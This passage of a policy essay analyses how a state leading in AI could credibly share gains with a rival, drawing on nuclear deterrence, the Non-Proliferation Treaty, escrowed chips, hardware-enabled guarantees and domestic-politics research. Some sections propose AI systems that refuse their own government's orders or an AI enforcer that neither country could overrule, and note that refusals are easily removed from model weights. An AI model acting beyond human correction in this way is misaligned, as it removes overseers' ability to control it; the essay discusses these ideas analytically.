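The threat of sabotage could also help a rival collect its payments. Suppose the leader owes the rival 10 a year and has an AI programme worth 500. If missing a payment creates a 10 per cent chance of losing the programme, the expected loss is 50, so the leader is better off paying. But the rival might not carry out its threat over one missed payment, because sabotage could lead to war.

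In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that AI projects are vulnerable enough for the threat to work, partly because most AI companies have poor security. They want states to avoid strengthening their defences in ways that rivals would see as a major escalation. The United States and the Soviet Union reasoned similarly in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited their defences so that each would remain vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and Khoja intend the arrangement to last some years, until states can move to agreements they can verify more reliably.

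A rival can protect itself through sabotage only if it knows when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states may watch chips and data centres and miss better algorithms. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said they were surprised. A state could miss a breakthrough and act too late to prevent the other state from becoming dominant, or it could mistake an ordinary cloud-computing project for a threat and start a needless conflict.

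Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence has these problems, with or without a policy of deterrence. They are probably right, but a rival that has agreed to fall behind depends more on its leverage than one still racing, so poor information is more dangerous for it.

Critics also doubt that the threat would be strong enough. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* questions whether sabotage could stop a determined state's progress, and whether anyone could monitor the limits that are supposed to trigger it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that the standoff is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can disrupt it. The leader is the state most likely to become too hard to observe or disrupt, because better AI could help it find intruders and repair its software. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyber-attacks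 and other sabotage, only missile strikes would be left as a threat, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

A rival's leverage also depends on how quickly superintelligence follows fully automated AI research, which Hendrycks and Khoja single out as the activity most worth deterring. They say that most projections put the gap at months or years, which would leave time to act. If it were days or weeks, as some of their critics fear, a rival could lose its leverage before its government had met to discuss the problem.

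### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a test

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. In the early 1960s, President Kennedy warned that the number of states with nuclear weapons might grow enormously within a decade. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that a treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states without it. Many of those states refused to accept a permanent division between nuclear haves and have-nots unless they got something in return. American intelligence had judged several of them capable of building a bomb.

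The superpowers changed the draft in 1967 and 1968:

- States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and accepted IAEA inspections that were not to hamper their economic development.
- All members undertook to help with "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of nuclear energy.
- The states with nuclear weapons promised to give them up eventually, without setting a date.

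About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, and nine have them, so roughly 31 have held back. Nobody knows how many did so because of the treaty, since some had American protection and others may never have wanted the bomb. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that Dane Swango, a historian of the treaty's design, rejects the idea that it was a trade of technology for restraint. He argues that the United States had not committed to helping members and kept helping some non-members. But Stafford and Trager also cite Rebecca Davis Gibbons, who found that the prospect of nuclear technology persuaded some states to join, especially after India's 1974 nuclear test led most suppliers to help only members.

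The technology suppliers shared also helped some states towards a bomb. Fuhrmann (2009) found in *Spreading Temptation* that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them. This was true even of help that seemed harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. His book *Atomic Assistance*, which the Rising Powers Initiative summarises, examines American help to Iran before 1979, Soviet help to Libya, and French, Italian and Brazilian exports to Iraq.

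Some of this pattern may come from how suppliers choose their partners. In another study of more than 2,000 nuclear cooperation agreements, Fuhrmann found that states tend to help their allies and the enemies of their enemies. Such countries often face serious threats and might want nuclear weapons anyway. Miller (2017) disputes the danger more broadly in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. Fuhrmann's 2009 study also found that states that joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme, as Stafford and Trager point out.

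The two findings fit together if civilian help makes a bomb easier to build while the treaty gives states a reason not to build it. Technology-sharing can hardly avoid combining the ability to race with a reason not to, because a rival that could not misuse what it received could not threaten to resume the race. Spaniel, a political scientist, argues in *Bargaining over the Bomb* that states can make credible deals in which a rising state receives concessions for not building nuclear weapons. A state that could still build them can respond if the concessions stop.

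Having the capability can provoke an attack. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, found more than ten military attacks on nuclear programmes, many of them on programmes that were officially peaceful and open to IAEA inspectors. In 1981 Israel bombed a reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. A leader that shared AI technology might similarly come to fear what its rival could do with it, and attack.

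The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an imperfect guide to a deal between the United States and China. Its main bargain was between the nuclear powers and mostly much weaker states. The United States and the Soviet Union did not ask each other to give up nuclear weapons in return for technology, and China joined only in 1992, as a recognised nuclear power.

States that gave up the bomb could also change their minds decades later. In 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon. Its bomb still protects it, even though the United States built one 61 years earlier. If an AI leader used its lead to gain a decisive advantage, a rival that changed its mind even a few years later might be too late.

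## Binding the leader before it gains the advantage

A rival that stands aside may no longer be able to threaten the leader by the time the leader's promises matter most. The leader would therefore have to bind itself in advance in a way that will still hold when no other state can restrain it. Patell and Guest see two main difficulties.

One difficulty in binding the leader is the power shift problem. A penalty that looks heavy today may look trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger. The leader's past conduct also becomes a poorer guide to its future conduct, because it behaved well when other states could still hurt it. The other difficulty is the type shift problem, which is that the leader's aims may change. New people may take office, or the same people may want more once dominance is within reach. A promise that President Trump made now would have to bind whoever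 holds office from January 2029. Since no official has ever held this much power, a rival has no record to go by and may assume the worst.

### Costs that an aggressive leader would also pay

To be believed, a state can send a costly signal, an action burdensome enough to deter a state that is bluffing. Patell and Guest borrow four kinds of signal from the political scientist Kai Quek.

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays it | Example |
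|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A damaged reputation after a public pledge |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Building a military base abroad |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining the base |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the money if it keeps its promise | A deposit with a third party |

Sunk costs often work for threats, because a state that is ready to fight has more reason to pay for mobilising its troops than one that is bluffing, but they fail for promises of restraint. Suppose the leader would lose 20 in a preventive conflict, and the rival will attack unless the leader pays for a signal. A restrained leader would gain nothing by exploiting its later dominance, so it will pay up to 20 to avoid the conflict. An aggressive leader would also gain 100 from dominance, so it will pay up to 120. It can match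 any payment a restrained leader would make, so the rival learns nothing from the payment. Instalment costs fail for the same reason, because the leader pays them whether or not it keeps its word.

A side payment made today is a sunk cost, so it does not bind the leader later. If the United States gave China 175 billion dollars' worth of shares in an AI company, China would be richer but could not conclude that the United States would leave it alone later, because a leader that meant to take everything back would make the same gift.

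Tying hands is more promising, because only a leader that breaks its promise incurs the penalty. In the example, a penalty above 100 would restrain both an aggressive leader and a well-meaning one, even though the rival still could not tell which it faced. A big enough penalty would also solve the type shift problem, since it would restrain an aggressive successor.

The usual penalty for breaking a promise is a loss of reputation, and Patell and Guest doubt that it would be big enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Other governments normally punish a state that cheats in later dealings, but a dominant state might not need those dealings. Patell and Guest do think there would be some penalty, because a leader might prefer being rich and admired to ruling as a tyrant.

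American law could raise the penalty a little. Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike, so that a president who ignored it would face more anger at home. The law would need careful wording. A bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. The president can also limit reports of some covert operations to a few congressional leaders. Congress could similarly pass a law promising China a share of AI wealth. Until a later Congress repealed it, a president who wanted to stop paying would have to do so openly.

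### Putting assets in escrow

With escrow, the leader hands assets to an independent third party and forfeits them if it breaks its promise. This is a reducible cost. In Patell and Guest's model, escrow works if the deposit is worth at least as much to the leader as what it would gain by exploiting its dominance. They call the idea speculative and think the United States would be very unlikely to agree to it today.

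If the third party returns the assets on a fixed date, an aggressive leader can wait until then and break its promise afterwards. Patell and Guest therefore suggest using AI chips, which the leader could leave in escrow permanently and still use. The United States could house a large number of them in a country over which it has little control, and train and run its models on them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This arrangement suits a promise to share AI wealth, because the leader would owe payments every year and the deposit would never be due for return.

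The deposit could instead be returned some years after the leader's AI reaches an agreed level. This would give the rival a period of relative safety to negotiate or catch up, but its share of the wealth would be secure only for those years.

The deposit must also be large enough to deter the leader from breaking its promise. Suppose the leader has promised its rival 10 per cent of its AI income every year, and its discount factor is 0.95 a year. Ending the payments would then be worth two years of AI income to the leader, so it must stand to lose at least that much. Forethought points out that escrow "can't hold wealth you don't have yet", so the leader could not deposit such a sum in cash before becoming rich.

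Chips kept abroad bind the leader better than cash does, because their value to the leader rises with its income from AI. But the leader could replace them. If its income is proportional to the number of chips in use, the share of its chips it would have to keep abroad depends on how long replacing them would take.

| Time needed to replace the lost chips | Share of the leader's chips that must be abroad |
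|---|---|
| Two years or less | Even all of them would not be enough |
| Three years | 70% |
| Five years | 44% |
| Ten years | 25% |
| The leader can never replace them | 10% |

These figures leave out the price of new chips, which would make cheating somewhat less attractive. They also cover only the money the leader would save by not paying, so a leader that could gain more by conquering its rival would need to have more at stake. A leader with very advanced AI might build chip factories quickly, so the top rows seem more likely than the bottom ones.

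Patell and Guest mention two other ways to keep the deposit valuable. The leader could add to it as its economy grows, or hand over things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as treasured historical objects. But a government ready to dominate the world seems unlikely to hold back to avoid losing an object like the original Declaration of Independence.

The leader might also take the deposit back by force. To make this harder, the host could threaten to destroy the chips as soon as it saw the leader attack the rival, so that the leader would have to strike both countries at once. But if the leader had a 90 per cent chance of recovering the chips intact, the deposit would have to be ten times as large to deter it equally well.

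A missed payment is harder to judge than an attack. The leader might pay less than its rival expected and blame a bad year. The host would then have to decide whether to destroy chips worth billions over a disagreement about accounts. Destroying them would punish the leader without compensating the rival. If the host gave them to the rival instead, the rival would have a reason to allege cheating.

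An automatic penalty would take the decision away from the host. Patell and Guest point to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which any party could report a serious breach to the UN Security Council. Sanctions would then return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025. The sanctions returned the next month, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. Even an automatic penalty works only if states can and will enforce it, and a leader in AI would be far harder to punish than Iran.

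### Making it impossible to break the promise

Any penalty may be too small, so Patell and Guest also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, which are steps that make a forbidden action impossible or very hard. A leader might build AI that lacks dangerous abilities, such as the ability to design weapons that could defeat a nuclear deterrent. Or it might build AI that has these abilities but refuses to use them against another country, even on its own government's orders.

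The refusal could begin with a model specification, the document that sets out how a developer's AI should behave. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into it, much as some researchers propose AI that follows treaties. The same method could in principle protect a side payment. If AI systems ran the leader's tax collection, they could refuse any order to withhold the rival's share.

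Developers cannot yet make AI refuse reliably. Users have often got models to do things their developers had tried to prevent. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply remove many of its refusals. A rival would therefore have to check the copy in use as well as the original.

It would also have to be sure that the leader had no secret systems, which could mean tracking most of the computing power in the country. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities (Alva Myrdal Centre, 2026). The centre compared 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and expects an AI treaty to need a hybrid of existing systems.

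Even if inspectors could see everything, AI that refused to design weapons could still invent materials, software or robots that people then used as weapons. Preventing this would mean banning much useful research, including some that was expected to produce the wealth the leader had promised to share.

The AI could also help build a successor without the same limits. Developers could try to make each system refuse to work on any successor that lacked them. But a rule that passed from one generation to the next would be hard to correct if it proved mistaken, and somebody could use the same technique to make malicious rules permanent.

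Limits built into chips could avoid some of these difficulties. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips that each carry a second processor in a tamper-resistant case. This processor checks what the chip is doing and blocks any computation that the agreed rules forbid. The chip accepts new rules only if all the member states, or a large majority of them, digitally sign them, so no government can rewrite the rules alone.

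Both sides would have to trust the hardware. Two hostile blocs could each make a security processor for every chip, and the chip would work only when the two processors' outputs matched. Inspectors would also test a sample of finished chips. If they tested one in 1,000, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised chips. That might be enough to catch a large secret project, but smuggling a powerful model out of the system might take only one compromised chip.

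A state that makes its own chips could leave the agreement by producing ordinary ones again. Others would have some time to react if they noticed. The technology does not exist yet, and Patell and Guest cite an estimate that it could take several years to develop.

Aarne and Petrie also describe a version in which each bloc can disable much of the other's AI computing power by refusing to renew an operating licence. They do not expect states to do this often, but they think the ability to do so would give states that are falling behind bargaining power to ask the leader to slow down or share its technology.

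Renewable chip licences may be the most useful device for side payments. The rival would renew the leader's licences as long as the leader kept paying, and could do this without strong AI of its own. Its leverage would last until the leader had built enough unrestricted chips to manage without the licensed ones. But the leader would have good reason to refuse, because if its hospitals, banks and armed forces ran on AI, the rival could use the licences to demand almost anything.

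Similar limits could apply to weapons. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. Deciding whether an attack has happened is difficult, and both sides would have reasons to deceive the system. The check is simpler for a missile that disables itself inside another country's airspace, because it depends only on the missile's location. States already lock nuclear weapons against unauthorised use, but those locks prevent launches by individual officers, not by governments.

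### Enforcement by AI

Forethought goes further and suggests that AI itself could enforce the agreement. Each side could install AI systems that punish their own country for cheating, or that retaliate when the other side cheats even if retaliation no longer serves any purpose. The Soviet Union built a crude forerunner called Dead Hand to ensure a nuclear response even if an attack had killed the Soviet leadership. An AI version could match its response to the size of the offence. But the rival would still have to confirm that the leader's system worked as described.

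The two sides could avoid this by building an enforcer together. Forethought imagines an impartial, AI-run military force strong enough to deter either country from breaking the deal. People have rarely taken a world police force seriously, because any force strong enough to do the job would be an enormous prize for whoever captured it. Forethought thinks AI might change this, since both sides could help design the AI's motives, check them and protect them from tampering.

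Having an AI enforce the agreement would require much better control over AI than anyone has today. The enforcer would also have to be stronger than the leader, so it would hold the decisive advantage itself. If it misread the agreement, neither country could overrule it.

A slower alternative is for the two countries to merge some of their functions, so that each depends on the other. European states did this with trade policy and, in many cases, their currencies, partly to make war between them less likely. Goldstein and Salib, whom Forethought cites, propose that rival powers develop the most advanced AI jointly. A rival with its own staff and computers in the project would be in a much better position than one waiting for a yearly payment.

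The hope that AI could help enforce agreements long predates today's systems. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, examined how controlling advanced AI would differ from controlling nuclear weapons. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) argued that enforcement would be harder for AI, because building a bomb requires rare materials and large equipment, while AI research needs only skilled people and computers. A state that cheated in secret might also become strong enough to withstand any later punishment.

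But Shulman and Armstrong thought that early AI systems might help solve the problem. If those systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a disaster, those powers could use it to enforce safety rules on everyone and develop the next systems more slowly.

Enforcement by the leader's own AI would make other countries keep their promises to the leader. But a side payment requires a way to make the leader keep its promises to others, and the leader's AI cannot provide one unless the rival can inspect that AI or has some control over it.

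In 1946, when it was the only country with atomic weapons, the United States proposed handing control of the technology to an International Atomic Development Authority. According to SIPRI's *Verification*, the United States would give up control in stages, and only after a workable inspection system was in place. The Soviet Union would have had to stop its research and admit inspectors while the United States still had its weapons. The Soviets rejected the plan and tested their own bomb in 1949. An AI enforcer could face the same dispute over who gives up control first.

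### Giving power instead of promises

Economists and political scientists have studied a similar problem inside countries, where a ruling group wants to buy off people who could overthrow it. The economist Ronald Coase argued that people who can bargain freely and enforce their contracts will reach an efficient deal regardless of who owns what at the start. Daron Acemoglu's *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) explains why this does not carry over to politics. A court can enforce a contract between two firms, but no higher authority can enforce a ruler's promises. A ruler who keeps power by promising to pay later can then refuse to pay, and if the ruler instead gives up power in return for future payments, the new rulers can refuse.

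In *The Political Coase Theorem*, Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas tested the idea in a laboratory. Groups reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit, even when they had to redistribute power to do it.

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argued that European elites gave poor people the vote because a promise of future payments would not have been credible. In their model, the poor can threaten revolution only in some years. A frightened elite can tax itself and pay them, but it will stop when the danger passes. If the poor get the vote, they become the majority of voters and set the taxes themselves.

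Suppose the elite can transfer at most 1 a year and the discount factor is 0.9, so a transfer of 1 every year is worth 10. A revolution would be worth 5 to the poor, who can threaten one now and in a fraction *q* of later years. If the elite pays only when threatened, its offer is worth 1 + 9*q*, which exceeds 5 only when *q* is above about 44 per cent. The poor therefore accept the offer if they can threaten revolution in half of later years, because it is worth 5.5. If they can do so in only a fifth, it is worth 2.8 and they revolt unless they get the vote.

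So a group whose strength is temporary needs power, but it can accept promises if it will stay strong. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later corrected their article's proposition about when the elite chooses each course, according to *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020).

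A rival in AI would resemble the poor in the second case if it expected to lose its nuclear deterrent. It could threaten the leader now but perhaps never again, so *q* would be close to zero and the promise would be worth little more than the first payment. If Fearon is right that the deterrent will survive, the threat will last and promises of money will be worth much more.

British history fits the argument fairly well. Parliament widened the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to almost 19 per cent by 1927. But changing values, competition within the elite and pressure from the middle class may also have contributed. The University of Exeter's *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* adds the objection that states could not collect taxes for large-scale redistribution before they extended the vote. Their elites may never have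 had a real choice between paying and sharing power. A ruling group might even avoid building a tax system that others could later use against it, and an AI leader could similarly delay creating the means to share its profits.

In the model, giving the vote to so few people that the elite keeps its majority achieves nothing, because the elite can still stop paying. Similarly, a seat on an advisory board would be useless to a rival, while a veto over new rules for every AI chip could be very valuable. The model also assumes that the elite cannot take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that people are hard to exclude once they have formed parties, but a leader with a decisive advantage might be able to exclude a rival easily.

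### Victors who bind themselves

The political scientist John Ikenberry made a more hopeful argument about relations between states. *Reflections on After victory* (Ikenberry, 2019) revisits his 2001 book about the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945 and the end of the Cold War. He argues that after a great war, the strongest state can dominate the others, withdraw, or try to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting order. Weaker states will cooperate only if they do not expect to be dominated or abandoned. The victor can reassure them by joining institutions that limit its own freedom and give them a say. In exchange, it gets an order that may outlast its lead.

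In *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, Ikenberry uses this to explain why America's alliances outlasted the Soviet threat that had brought them together. Many scholars had expected the alliances to weaken.

In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller praised the book as a first step but doubted that institutions such as NATO and the World Trade Organization (WTO) bind the strongest state. The WTO's later history supports his doubt. From 2017 the United States blocked the appointment of new judges to the WTO's appeals body, which by December 2019 had too few members to hear cases. This allowed the United States to escape WTO rulings while remaining a member.

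Charles Glaser (2019) objects that the theory of a liberal order mainly addresses relations among the order's members and explains much less about states outside it. NATO may have reassured West Germany about American power, but it did not reassure the Soviet Union. An American alliance of democracies that shared control of AI might satisfy Japan or France and still frighten China. To reassure China, the institution would have to include it and give it real power to block decisions.

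The postwar settlements were also less demanding than an AI deal would be. The United States needed allies, trade and bases after 1945, and it would have lost all three by mistreating its partners. A state with a decisive advantage in AI might need very little from anyone. Ikenberry's victors were more like today's AI leader, strong enough to shape the rules but still dependent on other countries.

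### Whether a bound leader is still supreme

If AI supremacy means getting one's way against all others and continuing to do so, a leader that cannot stop paying its rival does not have it. Patell and Guest note that this is partly a matter of definition. One could describe a state whose chips prevent it from turning AI into weapons as having no decisive advantage, or as having one and holding back, but its rival will care only about whether the limits work.

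The leader could promise never to attack its rival and still have the world's most productive economy, the best science and the strongest defences. In the even fight over a prize worth 100, fighting is worth 30 to each side. If such limits reduce the value of the lead to 70, the leader can pay its rival 35 and keep 35, so both do better than they would by fighting. A deal remains possible until the limits bring the value of the lead below 60, so the leader can give up as much as two fifths of what supremacy is worth to make its promise credible.

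If the leader accepts limits, the prize also becomes easier to divide, because the two states can bargain over how large its lead may be, what it may use the lead for and how much it must share. Their dispute becomes more like an ordinary negotiation as the leader insists on less supremacy.

How much the leader has to give up depends on whether narrow limits can work. Aarne and Petrie distinguish a sovereignty guarantee, which lets the leader advance as long as it does not threaten other countries' survival, from a balance-of-power guarantee, which stops it from getting too far ahead. Leaders would much prefer to guarantee only sovereignty. But nobody can list in advance every invention that might defeat a nuclear deterrent, and by the time one appears, the rival may be too weak to object. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect that rivals may push for a balance of power while they still have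 leverage.

A leader that is confident of winning has little reason to accept side payments or issue linkage, because its rival would do better to yield than to fight. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* similarly argues that a leader would have no incentive to join monitoring if it expected its lead to become durable and decisive. A leader is most likely to bind itself while it is unsure whether its lead will last, and the United States has reason to be unsure while China is only months behind.

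## Refused payments and domestic opposition

A state leading in AI could bind itself securely to a generous offer and still be refused. In Fearon's and Powell's models, each state is a single actor that accepts any deal worth more to it than fighting. But governments answer to people who may think no payment could settle the issue, or who may take the payment as an insult. The leading state's own public may also refuse to fund the payment.

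### Offers that make people angrier

Psychologists call something a "sacred value" if a person will not trade it for any material benefit. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, studied how people with such values react to peace offers. They questioned 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom supported Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All of them opposed compromise, but 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students and roughly four fifths of the refugees rejected it however much their people would gain.

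The researchers then showed each person, at random, one of three versions of a hypothetical deal. The basic version asked the person's own side for a painful concession in return for peace. Another added a material benefit, and the last added a symbolic concession by the other side. Three of the six experiments used these terms:

| Group | What their side would give up | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
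|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | 99% of the West Bank | 1 billion dollars a year from the United States for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Refugees | The right to return to homes in Israel | 1 billion dollars a year from the United States and the European Union for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Students | Sovereignty over East Jerusalem | 1,000 dollars a year from Israel to each Palestinian family for ten years | The same |

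Offering money made people who had not ruled out compromise less hostile to the deal, as Fearon would expect, but it made absolutists, who had ruled it out, angrier and more supportive of violence to oppose the deal. Even offering a life free from war or violence, as some of the experiments did, backfired with absolutists.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. They roughly halved the odds that a student would feel intense anger and disgust, and cut intense support for violence among settlers by three quarters. They did not make people more confident that the deal would work. So the concessions probably did not succeed by making the other side's promises easier to believe, and distrust alone cannot explain why people refused.

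The sums were small for what they were meant to buy. A billion dollars a year came to about 150 dollars per Israeli and was less than the United States already gave Israel in aid. The experiments show that offering some money can be worse than offering none, but they did not test how people would react to a payment large enough to transform their lives.

*Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010) tested a larger sum on a question closer to AI. In an online survey, 1,418 Iranians answered questions about a deal in which Iran and Israel would both give up nuclear energy and surrender their facilities to the United Nations. Some read that Iran would also receive $40 billion, or more than $500 for each Iranian. Others read that Iran would face new sanctions if it refused.

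About 14 per cent said that Iran should not stop its nuclear energy programme however great the benefits. The effects of the money and the threat did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined the two groups. Among the 14 per cent, who held the programme as a sacred value, adding either one lowered approval of the deal and raised the anger they expected from other Iranians. The remaining 86 per cent reacted much the same to every version, so the money did not measurably increase their support either.

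In a second survey, the researchers asked 579 Iranians about nuclear weapons and found no backfire. They suggest that Iranians associated nuclear energy more closely than nuclear weapons with sovereignty and national respect. That may be true, but only 75 people in the second survey held a sacred value, and the difference between the two surveys was not statistically significant. The participants were also volunteers, mostly young, male and educated, and more than 40 per cent lived outside Iran.

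Neither study tested the people who would sign a deal. Ginges and colleagues do quote Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas leader, who said in 2006 that if Israel apologised for the events of 1948, the two sides could talk about the right of return. But *What Sustains Wars*, a later review of this research, quotes Ramadan Shallah, who led Palestinian Islamic Jihad, as saying in 2009 that he would never accept a state of Israel. Leaders have a reason to talk this way whatever they believe, since a negotiator who calls something sacred may be offered more for it.

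Iran's government had called its nuclear rights inalienable, yet in 2015 it accepted strict limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The agreement let Iran continue enriching uranium on its own soil, so the government could tell Iranians that it had kept the right and only restricted its use.

Cavatorta, Groom and Sher (2025), in *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, also give grounds for hope. In spring 2022 they asked 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis to rank possible peace deals, each with eight terms on matters such as settlements, prisoners, water and recognition. From the rankings they estimated that both publics, on average, preferred 55 of the 256 possible deals to the existing situation. Their method assumes that people will trade one term for another, which absolutists refuse to do, and an average can hide a determined minority.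 But none of the eight terms was a cash payment, so the result fits the earlier finding that people will exchange concessions they would not sell.

It is unclear whether anyone regards a lead in AI as sacred. The Iranian study suggests that it could quickly become so, because the nuclear programme had acquired its special meaning only recently, with much help from official speeches. If the side that is ahead in AI wants its rival to stop racing, it might therefore do better to recognise the rival's equal right to develop AI, and ask it not to use that right for a time, than to open with an offer of money.

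### Accepting second place

A state may also refuse a deal because accepting it would make the state officially second. This concern for status, the standing that other states grant it, differs from the fear of relative gains, because a state that wants to be first for its own sake would object even to a leader that could never hurt it.

The best-known statistical evidence comes from Jonathan Renshon's *Fighting for Status* (2017), which estimated each state's standing from the diplomats other states sent it. States with less standing than their material power would suggest were more likely to start conflicts. Diplomat numbers are a crude measure, though, and other governments may send few diplomats to a state because it is already aggressive. *Status Seekers* (2010), by Deborah Welch Larson and Alexei Shevchenko, argued that states can seek standing in different fields, and that the United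 States could win more cooperation from China and Russia by recognising their importance.

Japan's experience with naval limits is the closest precedent for a country agreeing to second place. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted 60 per cent of the battleship tonnage allowed to Britain and the United States each, though it had wanted 70 per cent of the American total. In return, the other two promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which left Japan very strong in its own waters. The deal also spared Japan a naval race against the much richer United States.

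Many Japanese officers and nationalists nevertheless came to see the ratio as a humiliation. When Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi accepted further limits in 1930, over the objections of the naval staff, a nationalist shot him, and he died the next year. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and then demanded equality. Pride was not the only cause, since the officers also thought 60 per cent was too few ships to defend Japan. But within about ten years, the compensation that satisfied the government in 1922 no longer satisfied the country, even though the Americans had kept their promise about the islands.

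Careless remarks can also make a benefit less welcome. In July 2025, after Washington had allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China to resume, Howard Lutnick said on television that China was getting only America's "fourth best" chip. He added that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The word was unfortunate because Britain had fought China to keep its opium trade open. Some senior Chinese leaders found the remarks insulting, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders*. Three agencies then pressed companies to buy Chinese chips instead, according to Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*.

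Both articles rely on the Financial Times. The insult may have been partly a pretext, since China had been trying to replace foreign chips for years. The insult did not end the trade. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that companies asked Washington for permission to ship more than 3.4 million advanced chips to China in the six months from December 2025.

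Paying can also be humiliating. In 1797 French agents demanded a bribe and a loan before they would let American envoys negotiate. "Not one cent for tribute" became a popular slogan in the United States, even though the government was then paying Algiers not to attack American ships.

### What nationalism did to the trade in land

Fearon blamed nationalism for making territory harder to exchange, and suggested comparing the Congress of Vienna with the peace talks after the First World War. At Vienna, in 1814 and 1815, the great powers redistributed provinces to balance one another's gains, and appointed a committee to count the inhabitants. They consulted few Saxons before giving Prussia, which had wanted all of Saxony, about two fifths of it plus land on the Rhine.

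In 1919 Italy gained Trieste and the South Tyrol, but its prime minister, Vittorio Orlando, also demanded the port of Fiume, which the Allies had not promised him. When President Wilson refused, Orlando walked out of the Paris peace conference and went home to cheering crowds. He did not get Fiume, and his government fell in June. In theory, Italy's other gains should have made up for one port, but an Italian politician who said so would have faced a backlash at home.

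Nationalism can make a leader delay a concession until it is no longer possible, even when it does not rule the concession out. Cavatorta and colleagues cite a report that in late 1999 Ehud Barak, Israel's prime minister, was willing to withdraw from the Golan Heights in a peace deal with Syria, but held back because he needed time to prepare the public. The two countries never made peace. A president who has told voters for years that America must win the AI race would have the same difficulty explaining why the United States should pay China to stay out of it.

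### Who pays and who benefits

A deal can benefit a country as a whole and still harm people with the power to stop it. Fearon's 1995 article left out such domestic conflicts, although he thought they were very important in practice. The political scientist Jason Davis added them to the standard model in *War as a Redistributive Problem* (2021).

In Davis's model, one group inside a state receives whatever the state gets from war, and another receives whatever it gets from peace. The government cares about both groups but may favour one. It can tax either group to compensate the other, but some of the money may be lost in the transfer. Davis calls these losses redistributive frictions. They include the economic damage from taxes, the cost of collecting them, and the political embarrassment of paying an unpopular group.

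Without frictions, the government always chooses peace, even if it cares a hundred times more about the group that gains from war. Peace leaves more to divide, so the government can compensate that group for what it would have gained from war.

One of Davis's examples shows how frictions change this. Peace would bring the country 6. War would bring it 7 if it won and 1 if it lost, at even odds, or 4 on average. The government gives three times as much weight to the group that gains from war, but only 30 per cent of any money it takes from the other group reaches the favoured one. Under peace, it takes 4.5 from the other group and the favoured group receives 1.35. Under war, the favoured group ends up with 5.25 or 0.75. That group dislikes risk but still values this gamble as much as a certain payment of about 2, so the government fights. It would make peace if slightly more than 32 per cent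 of the money got through.

Frictions can also prevent wars. If the government cannot easily tax the people who profit from a war, it cannot use their gains to compensate the people who would suffer from it.

Davis applies the model to the American Revolution. British trade rules cost the colonists only about 0.6 per cent of their income, while the war may have caused the largest fall in income in American history. But the costs of British policy fell heavily on merchants and tobacco planters, who had influence far out of proportion to their numbers. The colonies had few taxes or spending programmes that could have compensated these groups. Davis does not present this as proof, and many colonists also cared about how they were governed.

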